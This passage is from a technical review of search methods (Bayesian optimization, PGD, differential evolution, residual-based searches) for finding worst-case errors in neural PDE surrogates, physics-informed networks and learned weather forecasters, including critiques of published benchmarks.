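where x̄ is the average field, the φᵢ are fixed shapes, and the λᵢ are their variances in decreasing order. The search varies only the first few coefficients ξᵢ, say between −2 and 2, and computes the whole field from them. For a periodic field whose statistics are the same everywhere, the shapes are sines and cosines, so the coefficients are just rescaled Fourier coefficients. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) used low-frequency Fourier coefficients in this way to make Bayesian optimization practical against image classifiers.

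The number of coefficients a PDE input needs depends on the problem. In *Targeted search shows that random-device testing underestimates worst-case error*, Roy, Yoo and colleagues (2026) found that 90% of the variance in their training inputs was in 187 components for Darcy flow, 19 for Navier–Stokes, 5 for a fluid-filled cavity with a moving lid, and 1 for the heat exchanger.

Darcy flow needs so many coefficients because sharp edges between two materials are hard to build from smooth shapes. The material maps are made from smooth random fields, with one material wherever the field is above a threshold and the other wherever it is below. A search could vary the coefficients of the smooth field and then apply the threshold. It would need fewer coefficients, and every candidate would be a valid two-material map.

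Keeping only the components with the most variance can discard inputs that matter, as the heat exchanger shows. Its 100 heat-flux values rise and fall together, so after standardization their single component holds about 98% of the variance, while inlet velocity and inlet temperature hold about 1% each. A 90% cutoff would discard both, although most successful single-input attacks changed one of them. The right coordinates here are the three physical parameters (inlet velocity, inlet temperature and peak heat flux), and Bayesian optimization works well with so few inputs.

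*Bayesian optimization on amortized search space* (2026) gives a bound that describes the general trade-off in searching only a learned subset of the possible inputs. The gap between the best result found and the true optimum is at most the sum of three terms: the loss from leaving inputs out, the error in learning the subset, and a search error that shrinks with more evaluations. A simpler subset reduces the search error, but if the subset excludes the worst inputs, more evaluations won't find them.

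This can easily happen with PDE surrogates. For Burgers' equation at the easier viscosity, the error is most sensitive to very short waves, so a search over the first ten Fourier coefficients would never find failures caused by those waves.

### Published Bayesian searches

There appears to be no published Bayesian search for the failures of an FNO or a DeepONet, and no comparison of all three kinds of search on either model. Sun's survey of earlier attacks on neural operators covers gradient, residual and evolutionary methods, but no Bayesian ones. Roy and colleagues considered Bayesian optimization for the heat exchanger but, without testing it, chose differential evolution because it naturally handles a mixture of indices and values.

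The idea is older than neural operators. A reduced-order model speeds up a solver by restricting the solution to a few precomputed shapes, and engineers often choose those shapes greedily. *Gradient-based Constrained Optimization Using a Database of Linear Reduced-Order Models* (2015) describes the greedy procedure, which finds the parameter values with the largest estimated error, adds the full solution there, and repeats until the largest estimate is below a tolerance. The estimate is usually a proven error bound or the size of the residual. In *An adaptive and efficient greedy procedure for the optimal training*, Paul-Dubois-Taine and Amsallem (2015) fit a fast-to-evaluate model to such an estimate to predict where the error is likely to be high. Replacing the estimate with the surrogate's true error would give almost exactly the search described above.

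Other fields already use Bayesian optimization to find failures. *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2022) searches a simulator for conditions in which a learned controller violates a safety requirement. *Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior* (2024) attacks image classifiers, using the loss of a second model that the attacker can inspect as the Gaussian process's initial mean. A PDE search could similarly use the surrogate's error against a fast, coarse-grid solver as the initial mean m.

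The nearest case with neural operators is a search for extreme events. Pickering, Guth and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering and forecasting extreme events via active learning in neural operators*, train a small ensemble of DeepONets that differ in their random starting weights. The average of their predictions is μ(x), and their disagreement gives the variance σ²(x). The next run goes to the input with the largest value of

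[ p(x) / p_μ(μ(x)) ] · σ²(x)

where p(x) is the probability density of the input and p_μ that of the predicted output. The ratio is large for reasonably likely inputs that lead to rare outputs.

In one test, the inputs were coefficients of an initial wave and the output was the height of the tallest wave at a later time. Gaussian processes began to break down as the number of coefficients rose from two to six. The ensemble of DeepONets still worked with 20 coefficients, and an ensemble of two did better than larger ones. With eight coefficients, choosing 25 runs at a time worked as well as choosing them one by one. If this also held for surrogate errors, 25 machines could finish a hundred fluid simulations in three to six hours.

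But Pickering and colleagues look for extreme solutions of the true system, including ones that the DeepONets predict correctly. Their method also deliberately skips improbable inputs. In an epidemic model with two inputs, it left a region with many infections unexplored because the inputs there were unlikely. An adversarial version would have to predict the surrogate's error instead of the wave height, and drop the probability ratio if every permitted input matters. It could still miss errors because the networks in an ensemble, trained on the same runs, may agree on a wrong answer.

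### Gradients, evolution and chance on the heat exchanger

Roy and colleagues compared differential evolution (DE) with PGD and with random changes on their four heat-exchanger surrogates. The table gives the percentage of test cases in which each method changed the prediction by more than 30%, in the order PGD / DE / random. As before, a large change in the prediction is not necessarily an error.

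| Surrogate | 1 input | 3 inputs | 5 inputs | 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | 0 / 12 / 0.3 | 10 / 16 / 0.3 | 10 / 30 / 0.3 | 36 / 36 / 0.6 |
| NOMAD | 16 / 12 / 0 | 30 / 22 / 0 | 44 / 50 / 0.6 | 82 / 66 / 1.6 |
| POD-DeepONet | 6 / 34 / 0.6 | 0 / 34 / 1.9 | 6 / 34 / 3.9 | 6 / 34 / 8.7 |
| S-DeepONet | 8 / 26 / 0.3 | 6 / 94 / 1.0 | 22 / 100 / 3.9 | 44 / 100 / 8.7 |

DE does better than PGD in 12 of the 16 comparisons. The gap is largest on S-DeepONet with three inputs, where DE reaches 94% and PGD 6%. PGD does better in three of the four comparisons on NOMAD, including the one with ten inputs, where it reaches 82% and DE 66%. The PGD comparison appears to cover only 50 test cases, so a difference of a few percentage points means little.

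Random changes succeed in under 4% of cases in 14 of the 16 settings, and in no setting do they succeed in more than 8.7%. Roy and colleagues conclude that DE exploits structured weaknesses that random changes would not find. But they tried only 50 random changes per test case, while DE used 6,000 to 60,000 evaluations. When one input is changed at a time, 50 random draws have a 39% chance of trying any particular input at least once.

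A single-input attack doesn't need an evolutionary method. Trying 58 evenly spaced values for each of the 102 inputs takes 5,916 predictions, slightly fewer than DE, and covers each input's whole range. A three-input attack has 171,700 possible sets of inputs, even before counting the values each input can take, so a guided search has an advantage there.

### Why PGD did so badly

Roy and colleagues blame the surrogates' gradients. They say POD-DeepONet has piecewise constant gradients because it selects from a discrete set of shapes, and nearly flat ones because its output has only 32 shapes per field. But the architecture they describe mixes all the shapes instead of selecting among them. The mixture is differentiable, and the small number of shapes doesn't limit how strongly the output responds to the input. All four surrogates use ReLU units, which tend to make gradients piecewise constant,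 but a constant gradient can still point in a useful direction.

POD-DeepONet should be an easy target for gradients, since practically all its sensitivity is in one input. At almost any starting point, the largest gradient entry would identify that input. Yet PGD changed the prediction by an average of only 2% to 6%, compared with 5% to 18% for random changes. Its success rate also fell from 6% to 0% when it was allowed to change up to three inputs instead of one, even though it could still have changed only one. Both results suggest that the search was badly set up.

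The step size is one likely cause. PGD took 100 steps of 0.01, so if each step moves an input by 0.01, the input can move at most one unit from its starting point. The allowed range, from −1 to 1, is two units wide, so half of all random starts are too far from the better end to reach it. With three inputs, PGD can reach all three better ends from only one start in eight.

Restarts would help, but Roy and colleagues don't report how many they used. They estimate that 100 steps take 5 seconds, and the PGD attacks on three of the surrogates took 3.7 to 4.7 seconds. This suggests a single start, unless several starts ran in parallel.

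A further difficulty with S-DeepONet is that many successful attacks on it raise the heat flux at the far end of the wall. The normal value there is about −2 in standardized units, if all 100 points share one scale. DE can replace −2 with 1 in a single move, but a PGD search that starts from the normal value and travels one unit only reaches −1.

Choosing which inputs to change is also hard for gradient methods in general. The usual sparse version of PGD takes a step on all the inputs, keeps the k largest changes and resets the rest. Once k inputs have moved by 0.05, a new one that moves by 0.01 is reset every time, however useful it might become later, so the initial choice is nearly permanent. A stronger baseline would try each input at both ends of its range, keep the best change, and repeat to choose the next input. For three inputs this takes about 600 predictions, or just over a second.

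The two methods also had very different budgets. On NOMAD with ten inputs, PGD took 4.7 seconds per attack, while DE took about five minutes and had fewer successes. On S-DeepONet, a software limitation made PGD take 52 seconds, and it still did much worse than DE. DE beat this version of PGD on three surrogates, but the results don't show whether gradients are useful on them.

### A comparison with larger steps

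A study by Roy, Yoo and colleagues, from the same group a few months later, suggests that the settings matter a lot. They simulated an FNO whose Fourier layers run on optical hardware and searched over 32 hardware settings, such as lens alignment, within assumed tolerances. The PDE inputs stay the same, so the stored solutions remain correct and the score is a true error.

This time PGD took 15 steps of 0.25 and then 15 of 0.08 on a range from −1 to 1, enough to travel almost five units. On surrogates trained with randomly varied hardware settings, it was the strongest single method for Darcy flow, Navier–Stokes and the heat exchanger. From one start near the center, with 31 surrogate evaluations, it reached 97% to 100% of the highest error that any method found. CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution and reshapes it using the results, reached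 73% to 90% after 1,200 evaluations. The largest error among 1,000 random settings was 42% to 71% of the highest found.

The ranking of the search methods changed with the surrogate. No method dominated on the cavity problem. For surrogates trained without varied settings, the strongest method was usually a simple one that moves one setting at a time from one end of its range to the other.

Roy, Yoo and colleagues also gave random sampling as many evaluations as all their searches combined (16,256), which the earlier heat-exchanger study had not done. On 24 surrogates, the error the searches found was still 1.21 to 2.26 times the error from uniform random sampling. Randomly setting each input to either the lowest or highest value in its range was a better baseline, and came within 10% of the error the searches found on 8 of the 24 surrogates.

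They offer a rough formula for why random sampling falls behind. If each of D inputs contributes equally and independently to the error, the worst case exceeds the average by about

√( 3D / (2 ln N) )

times as much as the best of N random samples does. For 32 inputs, this factor is 3.0 with 200 samples and 2.6 with 1,000, so extra samples help little. For three inputs and 100 samples it is about 1. The approximation is crude for so few inputs, but it suggests that a well-spread set of runs could be a serious rival to Bayesian optimization on the heat exchanger's three physical parameters.

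The study shows that a well-tuned gradient search can beat evolutionary search by a wide margin on neural operators. But it doesn't rank the methods for PDE inputs, because it varied hardware settings, did not test Bayesian search and gave each method a different budget.

### Which search to try first

The table is for searches that target the true error on the perturbed problem. Its limits of 10 and 100 inputs are rules of thumb.

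| Gradients available | Time per solver run | Inputs to vary | Discrete choices | Try first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate and solver | Any | Any number | None, or switches that a gradient can rank | PGD from several starts |
| Surrogate only, or none | Under a second | Up to about 100 | Any | DE on the true error |
| Surrogate only, or none | Under a second | Thousands | None | Reduce to 100 coefficients or fewer, then DE |
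| Surrogate only, or none | Minutes to hours | Up to about 10 | None or very few | Bayesian optimization, with a separate search for each discrete option |
| Surrogate only, or none | Minutes to hours | More than 10 | None | Reduce to about 10 coefficients, then Bayesian optimization |
| Surrogate only, or none | Minutes to hours | More than 10 | Many | Search with the surrogate alone, then check the best candidates with the solver |

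Solver gradients are still useful when the solver is slow. In Sun's experiments, a full gradient step took about as long as three or four solver runs, so about 30 PGD steps take as long as a hundred solver runs, regardless of the number of inputs. Bayesian optimization is more attractive when the solver has only a few inputs, or when the error has many separate peaks and PGD would need many starting points.

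The methods also combine well. If the solver is fast, PGD can supply some of the first candidates for DE, and comparison with the solver will rule out those on which the surrogate is right. If the solver is slow, the true errors at PGD's best candidates can serve as starting data for the Gaussian process.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test would give all the methods the same permitted inputs and use error relative to the solver as the objective for each. If DE can jump to any allowed value, PGD must be able to reach the same values.

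Equal budgets are harder, because one step costs a different amount in each method. A simple measure of the total is

cost = (surrogate calls × time per call) + (solver calls × time per call) + (gradient computations × time per computation)

plus the time that the search itself takes, such as fitting the Gaussian process. On Sun's batches of 50 Burgers inputs, 100 full-gradient steps take about 63 seconds. The same time buys about 370 evaluations of the true error per input without the solver's gradient. DE with 40 candidates would get only about nine generations, far from the 150 that Roy and colleagues allowed. A comparison at 6,000 evaluations per method would instead give PGD many times more computing time than DE. With an hour-long solver, only the solver calls and solver gradients matter.

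Each method also needs tuning, with equal effort and on inputs that the final test doesn't use. For PGD this means tuning the step size and number of starts, for DE the population size, and for Bayesian optimization the correlation model and the number of initial runs. The baselines should include random, evenly spread and end-of-range inputs, all using the same total compute.

All three methods make random choices, so a comparison should run each with several seeds. It also needs several trained copies of each surrogate. It should plot the best result so far against the computation used, because the ranking may change with the amount of computation allowed. In Roy, Yoo and colleagues' study, DE and CMA-ES were still improving when their runs ended.

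Burgers' equation would be a good place to start, because its solver is fast and provides gradients. Running the test with 3, 10, 30 and 100 Fourier coefficients, and then with all 1,024 grid values, would show how many inputs it takes for the other methods to outperform Bayesian optimization. Counting each solver call as an hour would show how the ranking changes for a slow simulation, without having to run one.

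## Searching physics-informed networks for large residuals

The searches described so far need a solver to confirm a failure, and most need one to find it. A physics-informed network can be searched without a solver, because automatic differentiation gives its PDE residual at any point. What the search can vary depends on the network:

- An ordinary PINN solves a single problem, so only the point (y, t) can vary.
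- A parametric PINN takes physical parameters as extra inputs, such as a viscosity or the numbers that describe a boundary or initial condition. The search can vary these along with the point.
- A physics-informed DeepONet takes a whole function, such as an initial condition or a source, and the search can vary its value at each sensor.

The residual cannot be computed for a surrogate that returns only the final state, like Sun's for Burgers' equation. The output does not include the rate of change ∂u/∂t, and any predicted field w satisfies the equation if ∂u/∂t = −N[w].

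### One step uphill

Let û be the network's prediction and r its residual. The search maximizes ½r², and by the chain rule the gradient with respect to the point is r∇r. For Burgers' equation, r = ∂û/∂t + û ∂û/∂y − ν ∂²û/∂y², and the spatial part of ∇r is

∂r/∂y = ∂²û/∂t∂y + (∂û/∂y)² + û ∂²û/∂y² − ν ∂³û/∂y³

So the gradient needs one more derivative than the residual, here a third derivative. Networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh have one, but ReLU networks are unsuitable because their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere.

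The search can be worked by hand for the Poisson equation −u″ = f on (0, 1), with u = 0 at both ends. The residual of the network's solution û is r = −û″ − f. If r(y) = sin(πy) and the search starts at y = 0.2, then r = 0.588 and r′ = π cos(0.2π) = 2.54, so the gradient of r²/2 is 0.588 × 2.54 = 1.49. A step of 0.1 times the gradient moves the point to y = 0.349, where the residual is 0.890. Further steps approach the peak at y = 0.5. If a step leaves the domain, the search moves the point back to the nearest edge.

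For a parameter, the equation itself changes during the search. If the equation is −a u″ = f and the network takes a as an input, then

∂r/∂a = −û″ − a ∂û″/∂a

The first term comes from the equation and the second from the network's response. Without the first term, the search would compare the new prediction with the old equation, repeating the fixed-reference mistake. A search over parameters or input functions usually maximizes the mean of r² over many points, because the aim is to find a problem whose whole solution is wrong.

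### How much error a residual causes

In the Poisson example, the error e = û − u satisfies −e″ = r, with e = 0 at both ends if the network's boundary values are exact. A residual of sin(nπy) therefore gives an error of sin(nπy)/(nπ)². The residuals for n = 1 and n = 10 both have an amplitude of 1, but the peak error is 0.101 for n = 1 and 0.001 for n = 10.

A residual search can therefore favor faults that hardly affect the solution. Suppose the residual is sin(πy) + 5 sin(10πy). Its peak is about 6, mostly from the second term, which has the shorter wavelength. Removing that term would cut the largest residual from about 6 to 1, but the largest error only from 0.105 to 0.101. This is probably part of why maximizing the residual worked so poorly on Darcy flow.

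The size of the residual at one point can also be a poor measure of the error. A residual of 100 on an interval of width 0.001 in the middle of the domain causes an error of at most 0.025, while a residual of 1 everywhere causes an error of 0.125, five times as much.

In *Adversarial Training for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2023) repeatedly retrained a PINN for a two-dimensional Poisson equation on points with high residuals. After 12 rounds, the largest residual had fallen from more than 6,000 to about 3.5, a factor of roughly 1,700. The relative mean squared error of the solution fell from 4.27 to 0.256, a factor of 17, so the network was still wrong by at least a quarter of the solution's typical size.

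A stability bound says how large the error can be for a given residual. For the one-dimensional Poisson problem it is

max |e| ≤ (1/8) max |r| + (largest boundary mismatch)

This is a useful bound, because a residual of 0.01 guarantees an error of at most 0.00125 when the boundary values are exact. For equations that evolve in time, the constant can grow exponentially. The Allen–Cahn equation, a model of how two phases of a material separate, is one of Li, Shi and colleagues' test problems:

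∂u/∂t = D ∂²u/∂y² + 5(u − u³), with D = 0.0001

If the initial and boundary values are exact and the residual never exceeds R, the error at time t is at most R(e⁵ᵗ − 1)/5. This is 29.5R at t = 1 and 4,405R at t = 2. The true solution stays between −1 and 1, so predicting zero everywhere would give an error of at most 1. At t = 1, the residual gives a weaker bound than this once R exceeds 0.034.

The Allen–Cahn equation also shows that an error and the residual that caused it can be in different places. Li, Shi and colleagues found that an ordinary PINN had a large residual near the initial state and almost none after t = 0.5, where its prediction was close to zero. The constant u = 0 satisfies the equation exactly, so a search restricted to later times would miss the error, even though the prediction there is badly wrong.

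For some equations, a small mean squared residual does not bound the error. In *Is L² Physics-Informed Loss Always Suitable for Training Physics-Informed Neural Network?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equations, which describe the lowest achievable value of the objective in a control problem with n state variables. They measured the residual r in the Lᵖ norm, which is based on the average of |r|ᵖ and gives more weight to the largest values as p grows. They proved that, for every p up to n/4, one such equation has approximate solutions that satisfy the final condition exactly and have an arbitrarily small residual but an arbitrarily large error. The result covers the mean squared residual (p = 2) when there are at least eight state variables.

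Wang and colleagues also proved that, for a class of these equations, a small residual guarantees a small error if p is large enough. The required p grows in proportion to n, so they recommend minimizing the largest residual. In the one-dimensional Poisson problem, however, the largest residual exaggerates the importance of a narrow spike. The right way to measure the residual therefore depends on the equation. In *Three-dimensional Collocation-based Robust Variational Physics Informed Neural Networks*, Służalec, Łoś and Paszyński describe a similar mismatch between training loss and error in variational PINNs, which enforce the equation only in an averaged form.

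A residual also measures only how well the network satisfies the equation that the programmer entered. *Silent Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) describes a PINN for flow in a cavity whose training was corrupted by using a Reynolds number (the ratio of inertial to viscous effects) of 40 instead of the intended 100. Its final loss was 0.004, but its error against the intended flow was 128%. The loss stayed small because the residual was computed with the same wrong Reynolds number.

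Solving for the error is a more direct remedy than choosing a better norm. In the Poisson example, one can solve −e″ = r for the error e and subtract e from the prediction. *Physics-Informed Inference Time Scaling for Solving High-Dimensional Partial Differential Equations* (Fan et al.) derives a corresponding equation for the error of a given surrogate and solves it with random simulations. On problems with up to 160 dimensions, the correction reduced the error of PINNs and other surrogates by 20% to 80%. The same calculation could rank the results of a residual search by their estimated error.

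### Early min-max training

Most residual searches are used to train a network. Training alternates between moving points to where the residual is large and adjusting the weights to reduce it there, which amounts to minimizing the maximum residual.

In *PIAT*, Shekarpaz, Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2022) applied PGD to the training points of a PINN. They found that the standard method from image classification worked poorly because it keeps the old label after moving the sample. The correct value at a boundary or initial point changes with the location, so they recomputed it. Inside the domain, the target needs no change because the correct residual is zero everywhere.

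They tested the method on the fourth-order Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, with a forcing term chosen so that the exact solution is sin(y + t). With 20 boundary points, the test loss was 1.08 × 10⁻³ for an ordinary PINN and 2.59 × 10⁻⁶ with adversarial training, a factor of about 400. But another table gives the ordinary PINN a loss of 5.86 × 10⁻⁵ for what appears to be the same setup, which would make the factor 23. With 40 boundary points, the two methods were almost equal, and with 50 neurons per layer instead of 100, adversarial training had 3.5 times the loss of the ordinary PINN. These figures are losses, so they mostly measure the residual, not the error in the solution.

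*Competitive Physics Informed Networks* (2022) keeps the training points fixed and trains a second network, the discriminator, to predict the residual's sign and size. The objective is the average of D(z)r(z) over the training points z, where D is the discriminator's output. Training adjusts the discriminator's weights to increase this average and the PINN's weights to reduce it. *When and Why Adversarial Training Improves PINNs* (Cao, So and colleagues, 2026) studies a related approach based on generative adversarial networks. Both papers use "adversarial" to mean that two networks compete, not that the method searches for inputs where the PINN does poorly.

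Wang and colleagues' objective is closer to such a search. It is the largest residual inside the domain plus a fixed weight λ times the largest mismatch on the boundary. An inner loop moves points to approximate these maxima, and an outer loop trains the network to reduce them. Wang and colleagues report that their method solved Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equations much better than several baseline methods.

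### White-box adversarial refinement

Li, Shi and colleagues' method became white-box adversarial refinement (WbAR) in its published version, *PINNs failure region localization and refinement through white-box adversarial attack* (2026). In the original Poisson experiment, they first trained a PINN on 500 evenly spread points in a square of side 2. Each round of refinement then worked as follows:

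1. Shift each starting point at random by up to 0.1 in each coordinate.
2. Take 20 sign-gradient steps of 0.02 toward a higher residual, and limit the total movement in these steps to 0.1 per coordinate.
3. Keep the points with the highest residuals and add them to the training set.
4. Retrain the network, and use the new points and the initial 500 as starting points for the next round.

(The printed pseudocode never updates the point between gradient steps. This is presumably a slip, because it would repeat the same step 20 times.)

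The table compares the results with those of four other ways of choosing training points. Latin hypercube sampling spreads all the points evenly at the start. Residual-based adaptive refinement (RAR) draws random candidate points and keeps those with the largest residuals. Self-adaptive importance sampling (SAIS) fits a bell-shaped distribution to the high-residual points and samples from it. The first three rows give the relative mean squared error of the solution, and the last row gives the mean squared residual.

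| Problem | Latin hypercube | Uniform random | RAR | SAIS | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, many ridges | 0.52 | 0.91 | 1.7 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Burgers | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.064 | 0.056 |
| Allen–Cahn | 0.53 | 0.033 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.018 |
| Elliptic, rapidly varying coefficient | 0.47 | 0.0017 | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.00029 |

The adversarial method has the lowest value in every row, though its lead over SAIS on Burgers' equation is small. RAR also searches for large residuals but did worse than uniform random points on all four problems, so adding points with large residuals evidently isn't enough to improve training.

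The comparison is weaker than it looks in the table, because several baselines converged in only some runs. On Allen–Cahn, Li, Shi and colleagues chose to plot failed runs for Latin hypercube sampling and RAR, but a successful one for uniform sampling. For the Poisson problem, they chose a Latin hypercube run that converged, although most such runs did not.

Both versions of the paper go too far in describing the search as independent of the size of the failure region. Gradient steps help only if some starting point is close enough to the peak, as Li, Shi and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere. If gradient steps can move each of 500 starting points by 0.1 per coordinate, an average of five points can reach any given location in the square. In a five-dimensional cube of the same width, the average is 0.005. Later rounds can move points farther, but only those that earlier rounds kept.

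### Moving whole input functions

*RAMS* (Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to neural operators. Its residual-based adversarial-gradient moving sample method (RAMS) maximizes r² with Adam, a gradient method that adapts its step size for each variable. The method can move the sample points in a PINN or change an input function's sensor values in a DeepONet.

Changing each sensor value separately produces jagged functions unlike those in the training data. After each step, RAMS therefore replaces each value with a weighted average of all the values:

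new f(sᵢ) = Σⱼ k(sᵢ, sⱼ) f(sⱼ) / Σⱼ k(sᵢ, sⱼ)

The weight k is larger for nearby sensors and comes from the random process that generated the training functions. The averaging keeps the functions smooth but sets no explicit limit on their height. If used as an attack, the method might just find larger functions, which often have larger residuals, so it would need a limit on their size. It would also miss failures on short waves, because the averaging smooths them out.

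The gains are large for PINNs. On Burgers' equation, adding RAMS to random sampling reduced the mean relative L2 error over ten runs from 0.181 to 0.010. Ouyang and colleagues also solved a Poisson problem in up to ten dimensions whose solution is a narrow peak, exp(−10‖y‖²). With 20,000 points, the relative mean squared error was close to 1 in seven or more dimensions when the points were random, but stayed below 0.01 even in ten dimensions with RAMS.

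Random points fail here because they rarely land near the center of the ten-dimensional cube, where the solution peaks. Only about 2.4 random points in a million lie within 0.5 of the center, so a sample of 20,000 contains 0.05 such points on average. Beyond that distance, the solution is less than 9% of its peak height. Adam probably helps the moving points reach the center because it takes steps of useful size even where the gradient is tiny.

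For a physics-informed DeepONet that maps a source to the solution of a diffusion–reaction equation, RAMS reduced the error on the roughest test functions from about 0.25 to 0.08. For an advection equation, it reduced the error by about 30% on functions as smooth as the training functions and by about 40% on rougher ones. The search added 2.1% to the training time.

RAMS can also choose new examples for an ordinary DeepONet, with a solver computing the correct outputs. For a wave equation, this reduced the error by 23% with 50 training examples and by 63% with 200. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the residual becomes a better guide once the network has learned more of the problem, which would make a residual search least reliable on a poor surrogate.

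### What training gains leave open

These results show that moving points toward large residuals often lowers the average error after training, but not how badly the finished network can fail. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, test their trained DeepONets on random functions and don't report the largest error a new search could find.

The best search for training may also differ from the best search for failures, because training benefits from points spread around the whole high-residual region, while an attack needs only the worst point. On the equation with a rapidly varying coefficient, Li, Shi and colleagues got the best network when they moved the points by only two gradient steps, even though more steps brought the points closer to the residual peaks. Letting the points move by up to 0.4 could make training fail.

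Evaluating an ordinary two-dimensional PINN on a grid is enough to find large residuals, without an attack. Li, Shi and colleagues evaluated theirs on a 256 × 256 grid, which gives the residual at 65,536 points. Gradient search is more useful for parametric PINNs and DeepONets, which have too many inputs for a grid.

### Direct attacks on trained networks

Direct attacks on trained PINNs are rare. Roy and colleagues note that earlier work mostly used adversarial methods to improve accuracy. One exception is *Is AI Robust Enough for Scientific Research?* (2024), in which Zhang, Song and colleagues attacked NNfoil-C, a parametric PINN for frictionless air flow around an airfoil. The network's 16 inputs are two spatial coordinates, the Mach number, the angle of attack and 12 numbers that describe the airfoil's shape.

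Zhang and colleagues changed only the coordinates of 200 points on the airfoil's surface. They moved each coordinate by 3% of its value, using a single sign-gradient step, and compared the predicted surface pressure with a finite-volume solution. Across six cases, the error was almost always above 10% and reached 20% in some. Random changes of the same size generally produced errors below 10%.

This attack moved the points where Zhang and colleagues evaluated the solution but left the flow problem unchanged. But the correct pressure varies from point to point, so the correct answers changed too. Suppose the pressure coefficient changes by 1 over half the airfoil's length. Near the trailing edge, a 3% change in a point's coordinates can move it by about 3% of the airfoil's full length, which changes the correct value by 0.06. If a typical value is 0.5, even a perfect network would appear to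 be off by 12%. Some of the moved points may also lie inside the airfoil, where there is no flow.

In another part of the same study, Zhang and colleagues recomputed the correct answer after each change to methane molecules, but they describe no such step for the airfoil. The airfoil figures therefore seem to measure distance from a fixed reference, and a solver would also score badly if evaluated at the wrong points. The larger effect of the gradient-based changes is weak evidence of a fault, because choosing the sign of each coordinate's change also makes the resulting changes in the correct answer add up.

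Zhang and colleagues also attacked a network trained to solve a two-dimensional Poisson equation. The largest perturbation, 0.3, raised the network's mean squared error to about five times the original. Four of the six smaller perturbations also raised it. For the other two, 0.01 and 0.1, it is unclear whether the error rose or fell, because they report only the absolute value of the change.

Huang and colleagues come closer to a proper test, since they attack a trained physics-informed DeepONet through its input function and compare its output with a recomputed solution. No published work appears to do the same for a parametric PINN by searching over its coefficients, boundary data or initial data and checking the results with a solver.

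NNfoil-C would be a good candidate for this kind of search. A search could vary the Mach number, the angle of attack and the 12 shape parameters to maximize the mean squared residual, then run the finite-volume solver on the few combinations with the largest residuals. Also running the solver on an equal number of random combinations would show whether a large residual predicts a large error in the surface pressure.

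## Weather models and shape design

Leading forecasting centers have begun to run some neural surrogates operationally, as Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*.

A learned weather model takes the current state of the atmosphere and predicts the state 6 to 24 hours later. The state consists of variables such as temperature, wind and pressure at every point of a global grid. FourCastNet, for example, uses 20 variables on a grid of 721 × 1440 points, or about 21 million numbers. For longer forecasts, the model repeats the step with its own prediction as the input. It is trained on about 40 years of past weather, usually from ERA5, a record that combines observations with a physical model.

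The reference solver for such a forecaster is a physical weather model, which solves the equations of the atmosphere numerically. The real weather provides the correct outcome for the original state x, but not for x + δ, because the atmosphere never started from that state. Only a physical model run from x + δ can show whether a changed forecast is wrong, and most published attacks don't include such a run.

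### Attacks on GenCast

GenCast, from Google DeepMind, is a diffusion model that predicts how the atmosphere will change over the next 12 hours. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in about 20 steps, guided by the current and previous states of the atmosphere.

Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, searched for small input changes that make GenCast predict false extreme events or miss real ones. Their method limits the standard deviation of the change in each variable relative to that variable's natural variation. In the tests on real events, the limit was 0.25%. If this is a share of the variance, the standard deviation of the change is at most 5% of the natural one, or 1 K for a temperature field with a standard deviation of 20 K. But the limit applies to the globe as a whole, so a search that changes only 1% of the area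 can change temperatures there by about 10 K.

Taking gradients through all 20 denoising steps would be slow, so the attack uses a shortcut described in *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera, 2026). The attack divides the noise levels into a few consecutive groups, draws one level from each and denoises only at those levels. With two groups, a gradient step through one 12-hour forecast takes two forward and two backward passes through the network, instead of 20 of each. The attack is otherwise ordinary PGD, and 50 steps took 14.1 seconds per event in the paper's setup.

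For the real events, Imgrund and colleagues searched for changes to the weather state two and a half days before peak intensity that would minimize the forecast rain in the storm region. The predicted storm disappeared, even outside the region they targeted. In a separate test, they changed the predicted path of Hurricane Katrina. They consider the resulting forecasts plausible, but they don't report running a physical model from the perturbed state, so it is unclear how much of the change is error.

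Ueyama and colleagues ran a restricted version of this attack on 219 extreme rain events from 2022. The attack could change only temperature and wind in one of the two input states, and they measured its effect 12 hours later. On average, it removed 95% of the predicted rain in the target region. The predicted rain almost vanished in India and Mozambique, with no increase nearby. They call this unrealistic. The attack did not change the humidity input, so the water should have fallen somewhere else or stayed in the air. The changes were also largest high in the atmosphere, where they should have limited influence on this kind of rain.

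Both arguments are indirect, and so is Ueyama and colleagues' test on GraphCast, a second learned forecaster. The same perturbations reduced GraphCast's predicted rain in India and Brazil, but not by enough in Japan. The test covers only three cases, and two forecasters trained on the same weather record can share an error.

They explain that they did not use a physical model because such models need a starting state in which wind, pressure and temperature are in balance, and an unbalanced perturbation may quickly die out. That outcome would still be informative, because if a perturbation dies out in a good physical model but removes a storm in GenCast, GenCast is probably wrong about that input.

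### When a physical model runs from the same state

One group did make this check, on typhoon forecasts. Pu, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone*, used FuXi, a learned forecaster, and WRF, a widely used physical model. They searched for the perturbation that most changes the five-day forecast around the storm:

maximize ‖F(x+δ) − F(x)‖, with the energy of δ at most 0.4 m²/s²

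This is the output-change objective. Meteorologists call the result a conditional nonlinear optimal perturbation. For two decades they have computed them with physical models to study how forecast errors grow and where extra observations would help most.

The energy limit is about the size of the error in a normal estimate of the current weather. A perturbation at the limit would average about 0.9 m/s if it were all in the wind, or about 0.5 K if it were all in the temperature. The search could change wind and temperature over most of the western North Pacific, except near the surface. It took 200 gradient steps and removed all detail finer than 2 degrees (about 200 km) from the gradient.

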